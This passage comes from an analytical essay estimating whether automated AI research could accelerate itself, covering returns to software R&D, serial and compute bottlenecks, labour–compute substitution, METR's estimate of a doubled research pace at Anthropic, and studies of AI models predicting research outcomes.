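The chess interval, calculated from the standard error of 0.15, is the narrowest because the data are by far the best. Stockfish's developers regularly measure how much stronger the program has become, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into equivalent savings in computing time, which gave them 255 measurements of output. For effort, they used the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work, gives the chess estimate the most weight.

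Even with good data, dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of yearly effort, a common shortcut, can give a misleading estimate of returns. For Stockfish it gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut assumes that cumulative effort grows as fast as yearly effort, which is false for a young project. If a new team stays the same size, its yearly effort doesn't grow, but its cumulative effort doubles during its second year. My rough figure of 5 for Moore's law would have the same weakness if chip research hadn't been growing steadily for a long time.

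For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of output per field, an average rate of improvement over several years. For SAT solvers, they inferred this rate by combining the usual two-year doubling of hardware efficiency with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. They measured effort by counting the people who had written papers that a database had labelled with the relevant topics. A single measurement isn't enough to test whether the equation itself is right, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

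Ho and Whitfill add language models, and their central estimate of r is above 1 when they measure effort by the number of papers. But language models also draw on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute, with compute counting for about two thirds. Their growth figures then imply an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would mean fewer doublings of effort for the same progress, and so a higher r.

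An estimate for future AI research needs further adjustments. Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for computer vision and make five:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training stage | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers that make new methods possible | 1.7 |
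| Improvements become harder as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with roughly a 60% chance that r is above 1. The final estimate is close to the initial one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Each adjustment depends heavily on judgement, and without the first, the result would be 0.6.

The adjustment for experiment compute is especially disputed. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter, whereas Ho and Whitfill think a simple model of the same problem would cut it by two thirds. With that larger cut, Davidson and Houlden's estimate would be about 0.5.

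In an earlier paper, Eth and Davidson (2025) also argued that returns might be high enough for automated AI research to keep accelerating. But both papers rely heavily on the Epoch AI estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### When automated research would speed itself up

The value r = 1 matters because AI research could improve the researchers themselves. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the computing power they run on stays fixed. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many of them, so research effort E is proportional to output A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

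growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Since r is λ/β, automated research speeds itself up at fixed compute only if r > 1.

For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 1. At r = 0.5, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. At r = 1, every doubling takes a year. At r = 2, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six, and the times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about three and a half years. This pattern, called hyperbolic growth, cannot continue in reality. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to turn such a curve into an S-shape long before that point, though they say nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

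With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 and their allowances for duplicated work and fixed experiment compute, each doubling would initially take only about 3% less time than the one before.

The condition is about whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation. Automation could still make research much faster at r = 0.8, but the pace would then gradually fall. If the company also kept buying chips, its AI workforce would grow faster than software improvements alone would allow, so progress could accelerate at a lower r.

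The condition also depends on how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, which existing estimates don't directly measure. The computer vision estimate is about how much compute it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning one is about how much practice a model needs. It is also unclear how to count progress that makes models more intelligent rather than letting a company run more of them. Ho and Whitfill note that any number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, might achieve very little.

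METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled provides some newer evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster, a speed-up this large means either that AI added more research labour than he had expected or that research effort produced more progress than he had thought. He thinks AI's extra labour explains most of the speed-up, so he only slightly raises his estimate of how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. He concludes that whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation "could still go either way".

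## Research steps that cannot be hurried or done in parallel

Some steps in research are serial bottlenecks, which even an unlimited supply of researchers, human or artificial, would not speed up. Some of these steps depend on an earlier result, as when a researcher can't choose her second experiment well until she has seen how the first one turned out. Others take a fixed time, such as a three-month training run or a drug trial that follows patients for five years.

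A project can also run short of an input that labour can't replace. In AI research this is mainly compute for experiments. A company with ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips would have to leave most of the ideas untested. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

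### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a 100-day project, researchers might spend 80 days on coding and analysis and 20 days waiting for training runs. If AI made the coding and analysis 100 times faster, that work would take 0.8 days and the whole project 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster. If the coding and analysis took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, which is 5 times faster.

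| Share of the work that runs 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0x |
| 80% | 4.8x |
| 90% | 9.2x |
| 99% | 50x |

A forecaster who measures how fast AI writes code is measuring s, but once s is large, the overall speed-up depends almost entirely on p. Raising s from 100 to 1,000 in the example would barely change the total time, while automating half of the remaining 20 days would nearly double the speed-up. OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but it expects overall progress to speed up by less because research has many potential bottlenecks.

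The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but a researcher who is waiting for one run can start on another project, or plan more carefully so that she needs fewer runs.

The same arithmetic applies to the efficiency of AI models. Suppose a model's compute is split equally between two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that one 100 times as efficient roughly halves the total compute, and progress then stalls until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this will likely lead to growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. Extending the trend from the middle of a spurt would predict far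 too much progress.

### Research that needs one line of thought

Thinking can be hard to parallelize too. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares distinguishes research that can be divided among many people from research that needs one line of thought sustained over years. His examples of the second kind are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. He finds it hard to imagine either happening unless someone withdrew for several years to rebuild the basic concepts.

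Soares uses invented numbers to illustrate this for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In his example, the problem needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, and the other 100 consist of four lines of thought that take 25 years each. Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four working on the long lines and 36 on the rest. Four hundred people would also need 25 years, because each long line would still take that long.

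Whole fields may also advance through steps that have to happen in sequence. Soares reads the history of mathematics and physics as showing that researchers often build their tools around slightly wrong concepts, and that better concepts come from a younger generation that grew up with those tools. If a field needs three such rounds, adding more researchers will not let it finish in five years.

One commenter objected that all these examples are theoretical, and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Soares partly agrees, since he thinks many people can study the behaviour of existing AI models at once. Most of the AI research described so far is closer to engineering than to general relativity, so his argument applies best to whatever part of the field still lacks the right concepts.

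It is also unclear how long a serial year would take an AI system. One that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could follow a 25-year line of thought in ten months if the work is all thinking. It would lose most of that advantage if it had to stop every few weeks to wait for an experimental result.

### How these limits affect forecasts

Something that slows research down can make its finishing date easier or harder to predict, so it helps to work through a few simple cases.

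If ten people search independently for the same idea, each with a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, their combined rate is 50% a year, and the expected wait falls from 20 years for one searcher to 2 years for all ten. With a constant hazard rate, the standard deviation of the wait equals its average, so it also falls from 20 years to 2 but remains 100% of the expected wait.

Adding researchers also can't remove uncertainty that they all share. If there is a 20% chance that no available approach can work, that chance is still 20% with a thousand people searching.

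Now suppose an idea takes six months to find on average, and the company then needs a one-year training run to use it. The average total rises to 18 months, but the relative spread falls to 33%, because the training run adds time without adding uncertainty. If ten times as many researchers cut the average search to less than three weeks, the total falls to between 12 and 13 months and the spread to about 5%. Automating everything except the training run would make this company only 1.4 times as fast, but its completion dates would become very predictable.

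That depends on the run succeeding. If half of runs fail and the company has to start again each time, the training stage takes two years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 years. OpenAI may have faced this during its two years of unsuccessful attempts to scale up pretraining.

If n steps must be done in sequence and each has the same constant hazard rate, the standard deviation of the total time is 1/√n of its mean, as in the square-root rule for yearly discoveries.

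| Project | Average time | Relative spread | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, one searcher | 20 years | 100% | 2 to 46 years |
| One idea, ten searchers | 2 years | 100% | 0.2 to 4.6 years |
| Six-month search, then a one-year run | 1.5 years | 33% | 1.1 to 2.2 years |
| Ten ideas in sequence, 2 years each | 20 years | 32% | 12 to 28 years |
| The same ten ideas, all pursued at once | 5.9 years | 42% | 3.2 to 9.1 years |

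In the last row, ten teams each look for one of the ten ideas. The project goes only 3.4 times as fast, because it has to wait for the slowest team.

These figures apply only if the forecaster knows how many ideas the problem needs. If she thinks it needs either four or sixteen, with equal probability, her average is still 20 years, but the relative spread rises from 32% to 68%.

### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

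Researchers who are short of chips can design experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models first, and drop weak ideas early, but they eventually have to test whether an idea works at full scale. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies raise their ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

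Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort F that a company gets from experiment compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens when labour rises a hundredfold, compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort rises | Limit with infinite labour |
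|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | not at all | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 5.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 10x | none |
| 2.58 | 35x | none |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work speeds up. At σ = 1, progress depends on the square root of the product of labour and compute. Compute eventually stops progress from getting any faster only when σ is below 1.

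Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and employees. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This suggests that compute substitutes easily for labor, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

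But the largest models were also growing, and an experiment may have to grow with them to be informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute as the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not economise on experiments. This measure gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on how compute is measured, the same data suggest either that labour can largely replace it or that labour cannot replace it at all.

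The lower estimate depends on a questionable assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, which gives little reason to trust the figure of a third.

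Whether automated research could keep speeding itself up at fixed compute depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, r, the returns to research, must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, it could happen only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, so that even a human team of constant size would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

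Forecasters who need a number have to assume one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the extreme assumption that progress in methods depends on experiment compute alone, partly to keep the model simple. In such a model, automating researchers would make no difference to that progress.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Cotra works backwards from that figure to a labour uplift of about ten.

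The calculation starts from the earlier range of 4 to 9, which is the square of how many times faster methods must improve. If methods normally supply half of progress and training compute the other half, methods must improve 3 times as fast to double the pace of progress. If methods normally supply two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause. Squaring the factor assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, that σ is 1, and that experiment compute grew no faster than before.

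Cotra then accounts for faster progress using up the easy improvements sooner. Human staff and compute grow at their old rates, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10.

An uplift of ten here means every researcher does everything ten times as fast. A company would need 46 times as many researchers to match that speedup, given the penalty for duplicated work that Davidson and Houlden assume.

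Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and the doubled pace it starts from is also a rough estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by an acceleration anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3, and attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They infer that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7. The table starts from a doubled pace, with methods supplying half of normal progress, and changes one assumption at a time. It does not account for easy improvements running out.

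| Assumption changed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9x |
| AI multiplies the pace by 1.7 | 5.8x |
| AI multiplies the pace by 1.3 | 2.6x |
| AI multiplies the pace by 3 | 25x |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 7.4x |
| Experiment compute is twice what the old trend would have given | 4.5x |
| Experiment compute rises in proportion to labour uplift | 3x |

The weight of 0.55 comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates that a fourfold labour uplift would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's method gives a fairly close 1.5 to 1.67 for the same uplift, depending on how much of normal progress comes from methods.

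The assumption about experiment compute is more doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, extra chips for testing their ideas become more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy them. He estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than 50%.

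According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tadepalli's argument requires experiment compute to have grown even faster than its earlier trend, which was already fast. We can't tell from total spending whether it did, because the total also includes the cost of serving customers.

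Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, surprisingly close to her estimate. This is weak support for the estimate, since her calculation could have matched almost any report between 3 and 25. The gains in speed that people report also tend to exceed the gains in the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value.

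### What eight times as much code implies

An estimate based on researchers' output does not require knowing what caused the overall speed-up. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026 Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this increase implies for research as a whole.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI doesn't help with the other half, and σ between coding and other work is 1. An eightfold rise in code then multiplies research output by √8, or 2.83. One might expect the answer to depend heavily on σ, but it hardly does:

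| σ between coding and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less of their time coding when AI speeds it up. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code easily replaces other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel out at an eightfold rise in code output, but they would not at, say, a fiftyfold rise.

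The figures also rule out a fixed ratio of coding to other work. With a fixed ratio, researchers could at most double the other work, by spending all their time on it, so they would have no reason to more than double their code.

The uplift depends much more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding than on σ. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%.

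A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. Kwa corrects for this, assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6.

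Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code because it has become fun. His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is 2.5.

This is a quarter of Cotra's figure. Part of the gap arises because Kwa leaves out any help with non-coding work and covers the spring, several months and at least one generation of models earlier. But if code output is still eight times its old level, all other work would have to go 12.5 times as fast for the total uplift to reach ten. If code output has risen since the spring, the other work would need to speed up less. Otherwise, either AI now helps greatly with planning experiments and interpreting results, or something besides AI labour caused a good part of the doubling.

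### Whether a compute bottleneck still lies ahead

If progress has doubled mainly because of extra labour, compute can't have been a very tight bottleneck. Davidson makes this argument by dividing AI's effect on its own development into three stages:

higher AI capability → more research labour → more total research effort → higher AI capability

A compute bottleneck would weaken the middle stage, because extra labour would add little to total effort. Davidson wrote in the first version of his post, on 12 November 2026, that the twofold speed-up "rules out" strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. By 18 November he had softened this to say that the speed-up counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. He thinks it more plausible that compute limits progress to several times today's pace, which the speed-up doesn't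 test.

The formula for research effort supports the weaker version. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight and methods normally supply half of progress. Doubling the overall pace then requires methods to improve three times as fast. At σ = 0.5 this is impossible, because no amount of labour can more than double research effort. At σ = 0.8 it takes a labour uplift of 14, compared with 9 at σ = 1. Estimates of the actual uplift range from about 2 to 12, so we can't use them to tell which of these two values is right. Yet without more compute, overall progress could never exceed about 8.5 times its old pace at σ = 0.8, while it has no such limit at σ = 1.

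Even the case against σ = 0.5 depends on the speed-up being large and on labour having caused it. If AI has multiplied the pace by only 1.3, a fourfold labour uplift would be enough to explain it at σ = 0.5. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute accelerated along with labour, we can learn little from the episode about what labour can do alone.

Davidson revised the first stage of the loop more than the second, because capability had risen by only about two years' worth of normal progress. Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the combined strength of the loop. By their figures, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%, so that doubling efficiency roughly doubled research effort. From reported gains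 in engineers' productivity, they estimated about 9% per point, which means doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. They also found that the figure had been rising.

Better data on substitution between labour and compute would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps with AI systems supplying the labour to save money. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

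## Predicting which research will succeed

A company that is short of compute for experiments can get more from its chips by testing better ideas. This takes research taste, the skill of choosing research questions and experiments that turn out well. Much of this skill is forecasting, and some models of AI timelines include it as a separate quantity. People still make most of the choices about what to research. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment that found no sign that any of four leading AI companies left research priorities or budgets to AI agents.

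Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas, of which 5% would work. If it tests them all, it needs 20 tests per success. Suppose instead that a judge reads the ideas first and passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The company then tests 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so 17% of its tests succeed and it needs about 6 tests per success.

The judge also rejects a fifth of the good ideas. That loss is worth accepting when ideas are easy to generate and tests take a lot of resources, since 40 successes would have taken 800 tests without the judge and take 230 with her. But the company never learns which good ideas it rejected. If the best idea is worth as much as all the other good ones together, rejecting it loses half the possible gain, and a judge may be especially likely to reject an unusual idea.

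A weaker judge can still save many tests. Studies often measure taste by the share of pairs in which a judge picks the better idea. The table converts that share into tests per success, assuming that the judge's scores for good and bad ideas form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Picks the good idea over a bad one | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Success rate of tests | Tests per success |
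|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 5% | 20 |
| 64% | 60% | 40% | 7% | 14 |
| 77% | 70% | 30% | 11% | 9 |
| 88% | 80% | 20% | 17% | 6 |

### Choosing between two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. They also recruited 25 researchers to make the same prediction for 45 pairs from language research, five to a pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing, and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%).

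A difference of seven pairs is fairly weak evidence that the system has better taste than experts. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 of the 45 right about 4% of the time. The system's 77% score on the full set of 1,585 test pairs is much stronger evidence that it has some skill. The experts judged only the 45, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset, so they too might have done better on the rest.

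The system's skill came mostly from training on past results. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% even with the search tool. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which is a little harsh because they showed the model each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as right only if it chose the correct idea both times. A model that guessed separately each time would do that only a quarter of the time.

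Experts also struggle to judge individual ideas before they are carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for research on language models, 24 written by an AI system and 19 by human experts. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic of their choice, without knowing who wrote it, and spent an average of about 100 hours on it. Experts had scored the written ideas beforehand, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects.

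| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and the human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be chance. More important for forecasting, an idea's score on paper was only weakly related to its score once someone had carried it out. Among the AI ideas, those that looked more exciting on paper even tended to lead to less exciting projects. The AI system used a model from 2024, and newer models may well propose better ideas, but human experts would still have misjudged these ones.

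### Predicting the result of an experiment

An early sign that AI models might predict research results came from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 200 abstracts from 2023 papers with a version altered to report a different result, such as a decrease instead of an increase. Neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, and AI models averaged 81.4%. A model's pick was the version whose text it predicted better. The models did much worse when they saw only the result sentences, so they were also using the background and methods.

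Such predictions may not take much scientific judgement. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained very small models on twenty years of neuroscience papers with all the text spelled backwards. The largest model still beat the experts. Its training data included nothing published after 2022, so it could not have memorised the answers. It had probably learned which results usually go with which methods, which helps predict typical findings but not surprising ones.

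*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test for AI research. AI models proposed changes to programs for eight old machine-learning contests, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Before seeing the results, five models predicted how much each of 269 changes would raise or lower the score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). According to a simple statistical model, a company that ran only the change Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best change.

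Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change raised the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted a rise of 1.2. A forecaster who can explain only half of the variation should underestimate large changes. With an R² of 0.49, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would predict a rise of only about 1.0, so the best model's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

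Records of earlier experiments help a language model a lot in predicting the results of new ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of some of them. They compared its predicted ranking of the experiments with the actual ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Across five research setups, giving the model past results from the same setup raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, past results from other setups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. Increasing the model's reasoning effort helped much less. On one setup, going from the lowest effort setting to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest setting raised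 it to 0.89.

Better predictions should lead to better research, though the gains so far are modest. In a simulated project limited to 24 experiments, Wang and colleagues found that using past results from the same setup increased the best improvement by 15.8%. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) added a screening model to a research agent so that the agent ran only its more promising candidates. This raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the screening model could also run small pilot experiments.

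In all these tests, someone else chose the research problem. Kanke gave six AI models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments. The models also estimated the chance that each experiment would reach a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415, including those ranked last, and three AI models judged the results.

The forecasts had some skill. Their average squared error was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who used only the success rate on the other papers. The rankings were less useful. In 38% of cases, the experiment that a model ranked first was the one that the AI judges valued most, compared with an expected 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment that the model wrote down first did about as well as using its ranking.

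The models also tended to rank obvious experiments highly, along with those likely to turn out as expected. Kanke found that the less obvious experiments reached their thresholds less often, but were at least as likely as the others to be sound, valuable and new. An experiment whose result everyone can predict is safe but teaches the researcher very little, so a good researcher sometimes has to prefer one that will probably fail. This limits how far taste can be treated as forecasting.

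### Forecasting discoveries

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested forecasts of whole discoveries. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly findings in leading journals and widely read AI papers. They tested six AI models on events that came after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 was the best at recognising which approach would work:

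| Question | GPT-5.4's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will solve the problem? | 79% right | 25% by guessing |
| Will a particular result appear by a given date? | 49% right | 50% by guessing |
| How could someone solve the problem? | 5.0 out of 10 | |
| In which month will the result appear? | Median error 6.5 months too late | |

A multiple-choice question includes the idea itself, which Popper and MacIntyre argued nobody can predict. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own solution, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. Yet the models' proposals were often feasible, which suggests that many problems have several plausible solutions and that it is hard to predict which one researchers will make work.

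Tests limited to AI research show a similar gap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with the research that people later published. The agents chose many of the same directions but seldom the same concrete approaches. Where their approaches differed, they tended to be weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 500 questions about where AI research was heading. The agents sometimes cited the relevant evidence but still predicted incorrectly.

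The poor scores on whether a result will appear are harder to interpret, because many of the questions are very narrow. One asked whether a study would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug makes morphine relieve pain better in mice without worse side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that none would, partly because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. The reasoning was sensible, but the finding did appear. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on events from before its training data ended, so the low score can't be due only to the difficulty of predicting the future.

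The date forecasts were too late partly because of the test's design. Every event in CUSP had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so every discovery whose date it had to predict came within about seven months after that. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred possible discoveries an even chance of arriving within three years. The test would include only the few that arrive within seven months, and her forecasts for all of those would look much too late. The results therefore don't show that AI models are too pessimistic about science in general.

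In a small comparison using the same evidence about 100 AI-related events, people were right 73% of the time about whether a result would appear, and GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any events they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the news.

### Reading a training run from its beginning

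Forecasting is easier once an experiment is under way. Researchers can stop a long training run if its early results look poor, and use the chips for another idea. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tests whether AI models can make the forecasts behind such decisions. Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, contains 682 real training runs. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, description and code, and predicts the rest of the curve.

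They measure skill against a very simple forecast, which is that the curve will stay at its last observed value:

S = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of repeating the last value)

Skill is 0 for a forecast that does no better than repeating the last value, and 1 for a perfect forecast. A skill of 0.66 means the errors are about a third as large as those from repeating the last value.

| Kind of run | Best AI model | Best conventional method in the main comparison |
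|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss curves | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Public runs by many different users, often with few measurements | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A smooth loss curve reflects the combined effect of a huge number of small adjustments to the model, and its shape so far contains most of the information needed to predict the rest. Curve-fitting software with no information about the experiment does almost as well as the best AI model. Information about the experiment helps more on reward curves, which record how often the model being trained succeeds at its practice tasks. On these curves, Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.43 with the experiment's description and code, and 0.33 without them.

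No method reliably predicted that a run would fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that later failed with 200 similar healthy ones. With 2% of the run's budget left before the failure, the best AI models rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. With 10% left, this fell to between 61% and 67%. When the team allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures, and it tracked the quantity the team had used to label many of them as failures.

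Language models could sometimes predict the effect of a change before it showed in the loss curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 36 pairs of small models, with one model in each pair having a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. The task was to predict which run in each pair would end with the lower loss. Picking the run that was ahead so far was right for 46% of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which also had a description of the change, were right for all 36.

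Such forecasts can save compute. The team took ten sets of pretraining runs that differed in a few settings and replayed the decision about which runs to continue after the first 20% of training. Continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest gave a final loss very close to the best in the set. Choosing the runs that were ahead at that point required continuing more runs to do equally well, so the forecasts saved 34% of the training budget in one group of sets and 43% in the other. The forecasts didn't improve on choosing the current leaders for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or reinforcement learning.

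As in Wang and colleagues' work, giving models more information helped more than having them put in more effort. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. Letting models work as agents, with a programming environment and literature search, changed their skill by at most 0.11 and cost 2 to 18 times as much as asking for a single answer.

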